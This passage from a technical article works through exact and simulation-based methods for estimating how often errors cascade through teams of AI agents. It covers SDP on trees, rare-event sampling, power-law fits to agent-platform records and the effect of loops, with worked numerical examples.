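The subtraction in the last line is why there are two messages for a failed parent. The convolution of the *A* messages gives the distribution of the number of failures below *n* if *n* has failed for any reason. Some of that probability belongs to runs in which *n* was not a seed and no child made it fail, so it could have failed only because of its parent. *L* contains exactly these runs, and subtracting them leaves the runs in which *n* fails by itself or through a child.

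A leaf has no children and therefore no failures below it, so *W*(0) = *L*(0) = 1 − *ρ* and *E*(0) = *ρ*, and all other entries are zero. The root has no parent, so case *L* can't occur there, and the distribution of the cascade size is

P(*C* = *a*) = *W*(*a*) + *E*(*a* − 1).

The whole program is a loop over the agents, ordered so children precede their parents. At each agent it combines the children's messages into *W*, *L* and *E*, then computes *B*, *A*⁰ and *A*. Checking some sums helps catch programming errors. The entries of *A* must add up to 1. *W* and *L* must have equal sums, because both describe an agent that doesn't fail without its parent. *B* and *A*⁰ must also have equal sums, which are smaller than 1 if *n* can pass a failure up.

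The proof that the method is exact also works upwards from the leaves. The equations are correct for a leaf. If the messages from an agent's children are correct, convolution combines them correctly, because the branches are independent once the agent's own state is fixed. The three cases *W*, *L* and *E* cover everything that can happen to the agent and do not overlap, so its own message is also correct. Repeating this step up to the root proves the result for the whole tree.

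### A coordinator and two workers

Suppose a coordinator exchanges messages with two workers. Each of the three is a seed with probability 0.1, and a failure crosses each channel with probability 0.5 in either direction.

The coordinator is the root and the workers are leaves, so each worker has *W*(0) = *L*(0) = 0.9 and *E*(0) = 0.1. The messages are the same for both workers:

| Message | 0 failures | 1 failure |
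|---|---|---|
| *B* | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| *A*⁰ | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| *A* | 0.45 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 |

The coordinator convolves each message with its copy from the other worker. For *B*, this gives 0.9² = 0.81 for no failed workers, 2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.09 for one and 0.05² = 0.0025 for two. Multiplying by 0.9, the chance that the coordinator is not a seed, gives *W*. The other lists follow in the same way:

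| Failed workers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.00225 |
| *A* ∗ *A* | 0.2025 | 0.495 | 0.3025 |
| *L* | 0.18225 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
| *E* = *A* ∗ *A* − *L* | 0.02025 | 0.09 | 0.0775 |

The last step adds *W*(*a*) and *E*(*a* − 1):

- no failures: 0.729;
- one failure: 0.081 + 0.02025 = 0.10125;
- two failures: 0.00225 + 0.09 = 0.09225;
- three failures: 0.0775.

If failures did not spread between agents, all three would fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Transmission raises this probability to 0.0775, 77.5 times as high. Belief propagation gives failure probabilities of 0.18775 for the coordinator and 0.16525 for each worker, but multiplying the three agents' probabilities gives only about 0.005.

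This example is small enough to check by deciding in advance which edges are open, meaning they will transmit a failure, and which are closed. If a group of agents joined by open edges contains a seed, all of them fail; otherwise, none do.

| Open edges | Chance | No failures | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0.271 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.171 | 0.019 |
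| Neither | 0.25 | 0.729 | 0.243 | 0.027 | 0.001 |

With both edges open, the three agents form one group, which fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. With one open, a pair fails with probability 0.19 and the remaining agent fails with probability 0.1. The weighted average of the last column is 0.25 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.019 + 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.0775, which agrees with SDP, as do the averages of the other columns.

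Each added edge doubles the length of the list of open and closed edges but adds only one step to SDP. Suppose the coordinator now reports to a manager, who has the same seed probability and the same kind of channel. The coordinator's lists don't change. It sends the manager the message *B* = (0.729, 0.091125, 0.04725, 0.03875), together with *A*⁰ and *A*, and the manager obtains probabilities of 65.6%, 11.8%, 6.7%, 10.5% and 5.4% for zero to four failures. Readers can test their own implementation against these figures.

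The same equations show which change to the team would help most. In the team of three, lowering every agent's seed probability by a fifth, from 0.1 to 0.08, reduces the chance of a complete failure from 7.75% to 6.2%. Lowering transmission by a fifth instead, from 0.5 to 0.4, reduces it to 5.3%. Burkholz and Quackenbush note that SDP makes the distribution an explicit function of the parameters, so a program can also compute the derivative of a tail probability with respect to each parameter.

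### Thresholds need a second count

Whether an agent with a threshold fails depends on how many of its neighbours have failed, so the total number of failures below it is not enough to determine the outcome. Three failures below an agent may include one failed child or three, depending on how they are spread across branches. Burkholz's version of SDP therefore tracks both the total number of failures and the number of children that failed first, meaning that the agent's own failure did not contribute to theirs.

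Let *H*(*m*) be the probability that an agent has failed by the time *m* of its neighbours have. In terms of the response function, *H*(*m*) = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*F*(*m*, *k*), with *H*(0) = *ρ*. Let *h*(*m*) = *H*(*m*) − *H*(*m* − 1) be the probability that the *m*-th neighbour to fail causes the agent to fail.

Each agent *n* sends its parent two tables. *I*(*t*, *s*) gives the probability of *t* failures in *n*'s branch when the parent has not failed, with *s* = 1 if *n* is among the failures and *s* = 0 if not. *A*(*t*, *r*) gives the corresponding probability when the parent fails. Here *r* = 1 if *n* failed without the parent's influence, so that it counts towards the parent's threshold, and *r* = 0 if *n* failed because of the parent or did not fail.

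The agent first convolves its children's tables in both counts at once. The result *I*∗(*t*, *m*) is the probability of *t* failures below *n*, including *m* failed children, if *n* keeps working. *A*∗(*t*, *m*) is the equivalent if *n* fails, with *m* counting only the children that failed first. The new tables are then

*I*(*t*, 0) = Σₘ *I*∗(*t*, *m*) [1 − *H*(*m*)]

*I*(*t*, 1) = *A*(*t*, 1) = Σₘ *A*∗(*t* − 1, *m*) *H*(*m*)

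*A*(*t*, 0) = Σₘ *I*∗(*t*, *m*) [1 − *H*(*m* + 1)] + Σₘ *A*∗(*t* − 1, *m*) *h*(*m* + 1)

In the last line, the parent's failure raises the number of failed neighbours from *m* to *m* + 1. The agent either withstands *m* + 1 failed neighbours, or withstands *m* but fails at *m* + 1. For a leaf, both starred tables have a single entry, which is 1 at *t* = *m* = 0. The root computes *I* as if it had a parent that never fails, and P(*C* = *t*) = *I*(*t*, 0) + *I*(*t*, 1).

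The refund team without its reviewer shows the second count at work. Each agent is a seed with probability 0.1 and thresholds are spread evenly, so the planner fails with probability 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1 when zero, one, two or three workers have failed first. The number of workers that fail first is binomial. If these workers don't tip the planner, the cascade stops with them. If they do, or if the planner is a seed, all four agents fail:

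| Workers that fail first | Chance | Planner withstands, cascade stops | Planner fails, all four fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.6561 | 0.0729 |
| 1 | 0.243 | 0.1458 | 0.0972 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.0081 | 0.0189 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

The sizes 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore have probabilities of 65.6%, 14.6%, 0.8%, 0% and 19.0%. Their average is 0.922, the same as the belief propagation result, but a cascade in this team reaches either at most two agents or all four.

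The language-model agents that Baumann and Starnini measured behave as if they had random thresholds. SDP would therefore compute the full distribution of cascade sizes on any tree of such agents from the measured responses.

The threshold version can also represent the independent cascade model, but only if all channels into an agent have the same transmission probability. If a planner relies more on one worker than another, its response depends on which workers failed as well as how many. Burkholz and Quackenbush's version handles this case.

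### What the calculation costs

Burkholz and Quackenbush compute the convolutions with Fourier transforms, which turn convolution into entry-by-entry multiplication. In the independent cascade model, an agent with *d* neighbours then needs about *dN* steps, where *N* is the number of agents. The degrees in a tree add up to 2(*N* − 1), so the total number of steps grows at most with *N*². The threshold version needs on the order of *N*² log *N* steps because of its second count.

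In practice the calculation often takes much less work, because most branches are small and their lists are short. For the tree of 181 nodes, it took 0.00078 seconds on a laptop. Burkholz and Quackenbush report that the version adapted to loops takes less than five minutes on a sparse network of ten million nodes.

An operator who needs only a rough distribution can group the sizes into a fixed number of intervals, such as whole percentages of the team. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to *N*. Separate processors can also handle separate branches. The choice of root affects speed. Burkholz recommends placing well-connected agents near the root, so that the first convolutions involve small branches, and keeping the longest path to the root short if many processors share the work.

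Fourier transforms introduce small rounding errors, which could matter for a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁸. For a team of a thousand agents, a program can multiply the lists directly instead. This takes about half a million multiplications for each type of message, roughly one per pair of agents, because any two agents' contributions are multiplied together at only one point in the tree. The subtraction that gives *E* can still lose precision if the two numbers are nearly equal.

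### Which agents failed, given the size

After a large cascade, or when planning for one, an operator may want to know which agents were probably involved. If the cascade has size *a*, the probability that the root has failed follows directly from the lists and is *E*(*a* − 1)/P(*C* = *a*).

Burkholz and Quackenbush add a backward pass from the root to the leaves, which avoids running the whole calculation *N* times, once with each agent as the root. The pass gives each agent the one message it lacks, which describes the part of the tree beyond its parent.

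To compute the message for child *n*, the parent first rebuilds its lists *W*, *L* and *E* from the messages of all its neighbours except *n*. If we mark these lists with a minus sign, and let *w*↑ and *w*↓ keep their meaning for the edge between the two, the messages are

*B*(*a*) = *W*₋(*a*) + (1 − *w*↓) *E*₋(*a* − 1)

*A*⁰(*a*) = (1 − *w*↑) *W*₋(*a*) + *w*↑ *L*₋(*a* − 1) + (1 − *w*↓) *E*₋(*a* − 1)

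*A*(*a*) = *A*⁰(*a*) + *w*↓ *E*₋(*a* − 1)

These are the earlier equations with the two directions exchanged, since the parent now plays the part of a child. The published paper has the wrong direction in the last term, a misprint that matters only if the two transmission probabilities differ. Agent *n* then adds the parent's messages to what it already has:

*W*′ = *W* ∗ *B*, *L*′ = *L* ∗ *A*⁰, *E*′ = (*E* + *L*) ∗ *A* − *L*′

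The probability that the agent has failed, given a cascade of size *a*, is *E*′(*a* − 1)/P(*C* = *a*). The backward pass takes the same order of computation as the first pass.

In the team of three, the results are:

| Cascade size | Coordinator has failed | Each worker has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

Each row adds up to the cascade size. If only one agent fails, the coordinator is less likely to be that agent than either worker is, because a failed coordinator has two chances to spread the error. If two agents fail, the coordinator is almost certainly one of them.

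In larger trees, the probability that a given agent has failed does not always rise with cascade size. Burkholz and Quackenbush also point out that agents in interchangeable positions have identical failure probabilities at every cascade size. An operator deciding which agents to protect can therefore test just one agent from each such group.

### Related calculations for AI agents

No published work appears to apply SDP to AI agents. Several groups have calculated how errors pass through agent teams, but they estimate each agent's risk or the whole team's reliability, or they simulate the spread.

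The closest inputs are in HalluProp, a method that Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, designed to predict failures before the agents exchange any messages. A trained model assigns each agent a probability of erring by itself and each channel a probability of passing an error on. These are the same quantities as *ρ* and *w*. HalluProp then repeatedly updates each agent's risk, *h*ᵢ, with the formula

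*h*ᵢ = 1 − (1 − *ρ*ᵢ) Π (1 − *w*(*j*→*i*) *h*ⱼ),

where the product runs over the agents *j* that send to *i*. The output is one probability per agent, so it has the same gap as belief propagation. On two-way channels it is also less accurate, because *h*ⱼ includes the risk that *j* caught from *i*. If the updates run until they settle, the coordinator in the team of three gets a risk of 29.9% instead of 18.8%.

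Training may compensate for part of this error. The method ranks agents well, giving a randomly chosen failed agent a higher score than a randomly chosen working one 84.6% of the time on average. But a method can rank agents correctly even when its probabilities are wrong, so anyone using HalluProp's estimates as inputs to SDP would first have to check them against observed failure rates.

Two other papers use Bayesian networks, which describe how the probability of each event depends on the events before it. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) starts from a range of failure probabilities for each agent and tests whether adding redundant agents makes the system more reliable. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) follows uncertainty through an example actuarial workflow, where the final certainty is 55%, well below that of the individual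 agents. A Bayesian network can represent joint failures, so a version with a running count of failed agents would be close to SDP.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, used simulation to estimate a tail probability for a model of agent networks. The model has 32 agents that can adopt a false claim, correct it and later become vulnerable to it again. They ran 500 simulations for each setting and counted how often at least seven agents started passing on the claim. In one series with a fixed amount of exposure per channel, this happened in 4.6% of runs when each agent had 16 neighbours and in 19.6% when each had 30.

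In another series, each agent divided a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours. The initial growth factor of a small outbreak was then 1.2 at every degree, but the chance of an outbreak reaching seven agents ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%. SDP could not have given these figures exactly, because the networks contain many loops and the agents recover.

### When the answer is exact

SDP gives the true distribution of cascade sizes if all of the following hold:

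- The communication graph is a tree. For other graphs, Burkholz and Quackenbush run SDP on a spanning tree and correct for the removed edges, an approximation known as tree distribution approximation (TDA).
- Seeds, thresholds and transmissions are independent of one another. A shared model or tool can break this condition even if the graph is a perfect tree.
- A failed agent never recovers. Burkholz suggests that a third state, for recovered agents, could relax this condition at a higher computational cost.
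- An agent's response depends only on how many of its neighbours have failed, and further failures never make it less likely to fail. The version for the independent cascade model allows channels to differ, but each attempt must succeed or fail independently of the others.
- The seed probabilities and response functions are known.

The condition on responses is strong for agents that read each other's arguments. In SDP, a working neighbour has no effect on an agent, and a failed one can only do harm. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on records of finished runs to estimate which agents erred. For each exchange, the model learns one effect on the receiver's risk if the sender was right and another if it was wrong. Either effect can raise or lower the risk, because a receiver may correct a wrong answer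 or replace a right one with a wrong one.

The experiments used teams of four small Qwen3 models. Considering the exchanges between agents, as well as the receiver's task, role and answer, improved the ranking of final answers by risk. The gain was modest, about 0.05 on the scale on which HalluProp scored 0.846. The content of a message therefore carries some information that a count of failed neighbours would miss.

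Uncertain parameters cause a less visible error. Suppose the operator of the three-agent team knows only that the transmission probability is either 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the type of claim, with equal probability. Using the average, 0.5, gives a 7.75% chance that all three agents fail. But the chance is 1.8% when the transmission probability is 0.2 and 18.0% when it is 0.8, so the correct figure is their average, 9.9%. The operator should run SDP once for each plausible set of parameters and average the resulting distributions, instead of running it once on averaged parameters.

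## Estimating the tail from simulations and from records

An operator cannot rely on SDP alone if the team is not a tree or its agents don't follow a simple response function. The operator can instead simulate many cascades and count the large ones, or fit a curve to the sizes of past cascades. Both methods require inferences about events that seldom or never appear in the data.

### The cost of plain simulation

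Let π be the probability that a cascade reaches some dangerous size. The natural estimate of π is the fraction of *S* independent runs in which this happens. Each run adds 1 to the count with probability π and 0 otherwise, so it contributes a variance of π(1 − π). The count then has variance *S*π(1 − π), and the fraction has variance π(1 − π)/*S*. Taking the square root and dividing by π gives the relative error:

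√((1 − π)/(π*S*)).

For small π, the relative standard error is about 1/√(π*S*), where π*S* is the expected number of large cascades in *S* runs. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 large cascades, however rare they are. If one cascade in a million is large, this takes about 100 million runs.

Published simulations of cascades are much smaller. Niu, Shu and Zhao found outbreaks in 23 of 500 runs (4.6%), so the relative error is about 20%. Watts saw one system-wide cascade in 1,000 trials near the upper edge of his range, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true probability of about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. If *S* runs contain no large cascade, the 95% upper limit on π is about 3/*S*, so 1,000 runs without one show only that the risk is below 0.3%.

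Whether 100 million runs are too many depends on what is being simulated. Burkholz and Quackenbush needed about 554,800 simulated cascades to match their algorithm on a tree of 181 nodes. The algorithm took 0.00078 seconds and was 18,790 times faster than the simulation, so the simulation took about 15 seconds, or 26 microseconds per cascade. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 44 minutes, and estimating a one-in-a-billion tail would take a month.

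Running real agents costs far more than simulating them. Even at one cent per run, 100 million runs would cost a million dollars, and a run with a thousand agents costs much more than that. Experiments with real agents can therefore measure only fairly common cascades. Estimating the risk of much rarer ones requires a model of how the agents respond.

The figure of 554,800 probably reflects random error in the reference that Burkholz and Quackenbush used, a set of one million simulated cascades, rather than a property of the tree. If their samples came from the same million runs, sampling would appear to match even a perfect algorithm at about 500,000 runs. An exact result has no sampling error, so its real advantage grows with the accuracy required. Their error measure also averages over the whole distribution, and sampling would need many more runs to match a rare tail.

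The algorithm's advantage was much smaller on a YouTube friendship network of 1.1 million nodes. Cascade sizes varied less there, so 28,300 samples were enough, and the algorithm was only about twice as fast. It was also inexact because the network has loops. Belief propagation overestimated the average cascade size, so Burkholz and Quackenbush ran 100 simulations and shifted the calculated distribution to match the simulated average.

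They also found that the algorithm was 68 to 485 times faster than running 10,000 simulations, a common choice for estimating averages, on random networks with mean degrees from 2.5 to 10. With 10,000 runs, the relative error is about 10% for a tail probability of 1%, but 100% for a tail probability of one in 10,000.

Burkholz and Quackenbush suggest combining the two approaches by simulating parts of a network and joining the results with SDP. Suppose a coordinator has failed, and each of the three branches below it then fails completely with probability 1%. If the branches affect each other only through the coordinator, all three fail together with probability one in a million. Estimating this probability with a relative error of about 10% would take 100 million runs of the whole team, but only about 30,000 runs of each branch, because the three estimates can be multiplied. Multiplying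 them is not valid if the branches affect each other in any other way.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the rare event more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose an error has to survive six handovers in a row, each with probability 0.1, so it reaches the last agent one time in a million. If a simulation raises each probability to 0.5, the error gets through in one run out of 64. Each of these runs has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁶, or 0.000064, which is how much less likely it would have been under the true probabilities. The weighted average over all runs is still one in a million, but 6,300 runs are enough to estimate it with an accuracy of 10%.

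A cascade can grow through a network along many routes, so it is hard to know which probabilities to raise. If the simulation favours the wrong routes, a route that is likely under the original probabilities will seldom appear, but will carry an enormous weight when it does. Until such a run occurs, the estimate looks stable but is too low. *Conditional-path Monte Carlo for rare stochastic dynamics on networks* (2026) states that poor choices can drastically increase the variance, and that good ones are difficult to find in complex networks.

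### Splitting, step by step

Splitting leaves the probabilities alone. It divides the path to a large cascade into stages and spends most of the effort on runs that have already come part of the way. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, gives a version with fixed levels:

1. Choose a measure of progress towards the rare event and a series of rising levels. For a cascade, these could be 10, 50, 200 and 600 failed agents.
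2. Start *M* runs. Continue each one until it reaches the first level or stops, and save the complete state of every run that reaches the level.
3. Record the fraction of runs that succeeded. This estimates the probability *p*₁ of reaching the first level.
4. Draw *M* states at random from the saved ones, with repeats allowed. Restart each with fresh random numbers and run it until it reaches the next level or stops. The fraction that succeeds estimates *p*₂, the probability of reaching the second level from the first.
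5. Repeat this up to the last level, then multiply all the fractions together.

If the stages were independent, the squared relative error would be roughly the sum of (1 − *p*ₖ)/(*p*ₖ*M*) over all stages. For an event with a probability of about one in a million and an accuracy of 10%, this gives:

| Number of stages | Chance of passing each | Runs per stage | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million | 100 million |
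| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 199,800 | 399,600 |
| 6 | 1 in 10 | 5,400 | 32,400 |
| 20 | 1 in 2 | 2,000 | 40,000 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few levels. Beyond that, extra levels add work without improving the estimate.

López tested splitting on a simulated wireless network that has to recover from long delays within five seconds. The available computation allowed about 4,167 complete runs, so plain simulation could not detect probabilities below 0.024%. With the same amount of computation, splitting produced estimates several orders of magnitude lower, but there was no exact answer to compare them with.

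The method is attractive for AI agents because it requires only the ability to save a team's state and restart from it, without any transmission probabilities. The saved state would have to include every agent's context and memory, and any files or databases the team has changed.

The method's weakness is that it measures progress by a single number. *Rare-event sampling for stochastic dynamics in network systems using cluster updates* (Sun, Moody and Barthel, 2026) points out that such a number can hide obstacles in an uneven network. For example, two runs of a team with an orchestrator may each have four failed agents, but only the run in which the orchestrator has accepted the error is likely to grow. If just three of the saved states include a failed orchestrator, nearly all later runs will descend from those three. The thousands of runs at the last level are then far from independent,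 and the formula above understates the error. An operator could reduce the problem by making the orchestrator's failure a separate level.

### Rare errors in a single agent

Some of the same methods can estimate how often an agent errs by itself, which experiments with planted errors do not measure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often small language models produce a particular rare token. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both did better than plain sampling.

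Importance sampling can fail completely for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no input that produced them, so the estimate was zero. Using zero as the seed probability in a cascade calculation would imply that cascades never start. Parulekar and Liu's method applies splitting to the model's activations and gives an estimate of zero less often. It was usually more accurate than the best earlier method, which tended to overestimate. They note, however, that an estimate that errs on the high side may be preferable when auditing for catastrophic risks. The models had only one to four layers, so it is unclear how well these methods work for the models that agents use.

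*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a model is to misbehave on each query in a small test set, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the larger number of queries in a full deployment. This requires future queries to resemble past ones.

### Exploring the whole range of sizes

If a model of the agents is available, a Markov chain can reach far smaller probabilities. Feld and Hartmann (2021), in *Large-deviations of the SIR model around the epidemic threshold*, simulated epidemics on a fixed network, starting from one infected node. They stored every random number a run might need in a long list, so that the list completely determined the outcome. At each step they changed some of the numbers, ran the epidemic again and noted its new size. If *g* is the current estimate of how probable each size is, they accepted the change with probability

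min(1, *g*(old size)/*g*(new size)).

The chain always accepts a move to a rarer size but only sometimes accepts a move to a more common one, so it visits all sizes about equally often. The estimate *g* improves as the chain runs. In a second phase, *g* was held fixed during the run and then corrected using the number of visits to each size.

Rare-event simulation measured probability densities down to 10⁻¹¹⁵ with about 3.1 billion runs on a network of 6,400 nodes. Plain simulation would have needed about 3 × 10¹⁰⁵ times as much computing power. The two methods agreed closely at the probabilities that plain simulation could measure. At the epidemic threshold, most outbreaks either died out almost at once or infected about 80% of the nodes, and sizes in between became exponentially rarer as the network grew.

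Probabilities as small as 10⁻¹¹⁵ have no practical meaning for a team of agents, because even a one-in-a-million chance that the model is wrong would outweigh them. The method is useful for estimating less extreme tail probabilities and for collecting examples of large cascades to study.

Sun and colleagues designed a method for that second purpose. It changes large connected parts of a cascade's history at once, and every history it generates reaches a chosen minimum size. The resulting sample shows how large cascades happen, but is not enough to estimate their probability. They applied the method to an epidemic on a network of 8,623 nodes, where about one outbreak in a thousand grew to at least 1,200 simultaneous infections. The average course of the outbreaks it generated agreed well with plain simulation, apart from small deviations. Large outbreaks usually started at exceptionally central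 nodes but infected a much broader group.

### Message passing for atypical cascades

Altarelli, Braunstein and colleagues (2013), in *Large deviations of cascade processes on graphs*, do the reweighting by calculation instead of simulation. They use a threshold model with fixed thresholds, so chance enters only through the choice of seeds. A history of the cascade is a list of the times at which the agents fail, with 0 for a seed and infinity for an agent that never fails. Each possible history receives the weight

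exp(−*μ* × number of seeds + *ε* × number of failed agents).

With *ε* = 0, the weights describe ordinary random seeds. A positive *ε* favours histories in which a few seeds bring down many agents. Belief propagation computes the properties of these histories without generating them.

Rewarding a large final size makes late events informative about early ones, so each message must carry more than a single probability. The message from agent *i* to agent *j* is a table with one entry for each pair of their failure times. Like ordinary belief propagation, the method is exact only on trees.

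In one example, every agent has three neighbours and fails once two of them have failed. If the agents that fail at the start (the seeds) are chosen at random in a very large network, at least half of the agents must be seeds for everyone to fail. A related algorithm found sets of seeds that made everyone fail with only 25.3% of the agents. Message passing can also estimate how many such sets exist. Dividing that number by the number of all sets of the same size gives the probability of picking one by accident, which shrinks exponentially as the network grows. The 25.3% figure is therefore more relevant to an attacker who can choose where to plant errors than to errors that arise at random.

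If every agent has four neighbours and fails once two of them have failed, the cascade appears suddenly when random seeds exceed 11.1% of the network. The reweighted equations would have been most useful near this point, but they did not converge there. The related algorithm still found sets of seeds that trigger the cascade with only 9.4% of the agents. Altarelli and colleagues suspect that distant agents become strongly correlated near this point, which belief propagation cannot represent.

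Crotti and Braunstein (2023), in *Matrix Product Belief Propagation for reweighted stochastic dynamics over graphs*, extended the approach to random transmission and to nodes that can fail again after recovering. On a random network of 23 nodes, given the final state of half the nodes, their estimates had a correlation of 0.9986 with those from a million simulations. They note that on harder problems, where simulation fails, there is little to compare the results with. For cascades without recovery, SDP can provide some of the missing comparisons, because an operator can first test a rare-event method on a tree with a similar number of agents, where the exact tail is known.

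### Curves fitted to recorded cascades

Records of past cascades include effects that a model may miss. Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents post, has produced the largest public records so far. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* covers 90,704 agents over three weeks in early 2026 and identifies 10,323 cascades. Above a size of 104, the probability of a cascade of size *x* falls roughly as *x*^(−α), with α = 2.57 (95% confidence interval 2.54 to 2.60).

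It is doubtful that these are cascades in the causal sense. The study groups posts that share a phrase of two to five words and treats the earliest as the source, but agents that run on the same few language models will often use the same two-word phrase without having read each other's posts. The study's tests for contagion also give conflicting results. In one, the first exposures to a phrase make an agent more likely to adopt it, while in the other, each further exposure cuts the rate of adoption by 47%.

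The totals don't match the fitted curve either. The study counts 8.6 million adoptions, or about 830 per cascade, but under the fitted curve even the cascades larger than 104 would average only about 290. Either the study measures size in some other way, or the curve misses much of the spread.

Even if the cascades were genuine, the curve would not determine the tail. The study's test could not distinguish a pure power law from a truncated one (p = 0.997). A truncated power law has an exponential cut-off, like the Borel distribution.

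The choice matters greatly for extrapolation. Suppose that 5,000 of the recorded cascades are larger than 104. A pure power law then predicts an average of only 0.3 cascades above 50,000, so the data can hardly show whether the curve bends there. On average, a truncated law with a cut-off of 50,000 would fit such data worse by only about one unit of log-likelihood, which is too little for the usual test to reject it. The two curves give these chances that a cascade above 104 reaches a larger size:

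| Size reached | Pure power law | Cut-off at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.077% | 0.052% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 920,000 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 100 billion |

The curves nearly coincide where there are data, but they differ by a factor of 19 at 100,000 and by a factor of about 170,000 at 500,000. The confidence interval for the exponent does not reflect this gap, because it assumes that the power law continues. Varying the exponent across that interval changes the pure power law's estimate at 100,000 by only about 20% in either direction.

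*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* gives better evidence of causation, because it links each step of the agents' work to the earlier steps it refers to. Its experiments covered more than 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning and question-answering tasks. Truncated power laws fitted the data best, with overall exponents between 2.16 and 2.71. For individual combinations of task and network, the exponents ranged from 1.82 to 3.07 and the cut-offs from 4 to 61.

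The cut-off clearly matters in these data. For the total activity that follows from one claim, the exponent is 2.22, and the largest of the 123,400 cascades in the tail has 1,320 steps. A power law with the same exponent but no cut-off would predict more than 200 larger cascades. But cascade size here counts delegations, revisions and objections, most of which may be useful work, so it does not measure how many agents fail.

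The largest cascade grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85. A larger team also starts more cascades, and the largest of many draws from a heavy-tailed distribution grows with the number of draws. This effect alone gives a predicted power of 0.82, so the growth does not necessarily mean that each cascade becomes more dangerous in a larger team.

A newer Moltbook record shows that the shape of the tail can change over time. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from January to October 2026 for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. In the launch phase, the number of comments per post closely followed a power law with an exponent of about 2.0. Over all eight months, a lognormal distribution or a power law with a cut-off fitted better. The phrase cascades were recorded in the platform's first weeks, so their apparent power law may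 also have been temporary.

Spam can also dominate the tail. De Marzo and colleagues removed 0.8% of posts because automated accounts had flooded them, and these posts held about half of all stored comments. As the remaining discussions grew, they became wider but hardly deeper, because most agents replied directly to the original post. In a branching process near its critical point, depth and width would both grow as the square root of the number of comments, so even the long discussions that remained do not look like errors passing from agent to agent.

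Large power-grid blackouts in North America follow a heavy-tailed distribution, but *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) cites work that links the power law to a critical level of load. A curve fitted to an agent team's quiet weeks may likewise give the wrong tail for its busiest ones.

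## Loops in the communication graph

SDP is exact for the refund team only without the reviewer. The reviewer creates loops in the graph because it reads the work of agents that already depend on one another. Any team whose agents check, compare or vote on each other's work is likely to have loops for the same reason. In this section, seeds are still independent and failures are still permanent, so every error in SDP's results comes from the shape of the graph.

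### One failure, counted twice

Suppose a planner sends instructions to two workers, which both send their results to a reviewer. The planner and the workers are each seeds with probability 0.1, and a worker always accepts a wrong claim from the planner, so each worker fails with probability 0.19. The four channels form a loop, although they are one-way and no message can travel all the way around it.

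Message passing treats the two workers as independent. In reality, both fail whenever the planner does. If the reviewer makes no errors of its own, the results are:

| The reviewer fails if | Message passing | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| at least one worker has failed | 34.4% | 27.1% |
| both workers have failed | 3.6% | 10.9% |

Message passing treats the two workers' failures as independent, even though an error by the planner can cause both. It therefore overestimates the risk when one failed worker is enough to make the reviewer fail, and underestimates it threefold when the reviewer fails only if both workers do.

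On a graph with loops, message passing never underestimates an agent's probability of failure in epidemic models, which include the independent cascade model. *A message passing approach for general epidemic models* (Karrer and Newman, 2010) proves this by deciding in advance which channels will transmit. Let *n* be the number of other agents with a route of transmitting channels to a given agent. That agent survives only if neither it nor any of those *n* agents is a seed, which has probability (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ⁺¹. Message passing counts the agents behind each neighbour and adds up the counts. An agent with routes through two neighbours is counted twice, so the sum is at least *n* and the estimated survival probability is never too high. Message passing also averages over each neighbour's count separately, which can lower the estimate further but never raise it.

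Message passing therefore gives an upper bound on each agent's risk and on the expected cascade size in these models. It doesn't give an upper bound on the tail of the cascade size distribution, and the second row of the table shows that the bound fails for threshold models.

Using the tree equations on a network with loops is called loopy belief propagation. For some problems the messages never settle and, according to *Message passing methods on complex networks* (2022), may fall into cycles or chaos. This can't happen in the cascade models here, because the messages start at the seed probabilities and can only rise, but they may settle at values far too high.

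Even long loops can cause this. *Disentangling epidemics and percolation* (2026) shows that on locally tree-like networks with long loops, message passing from given seeds does not by itself give the probability of infection from those seeds. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents with *m* = 1.5, the average cascade from a single seed is about 340 agents, but loopy belief propagation should settle near 583, the typical size of a large cascade. This is because even a tiny probability that returns through the long loops grows until it sustains itself. The equations cannot represent a cascade that has already died out. The error disappears if there are so many seeds that at least one almost certainly starts a large cascade.

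### Tree distribution approximation, step by step

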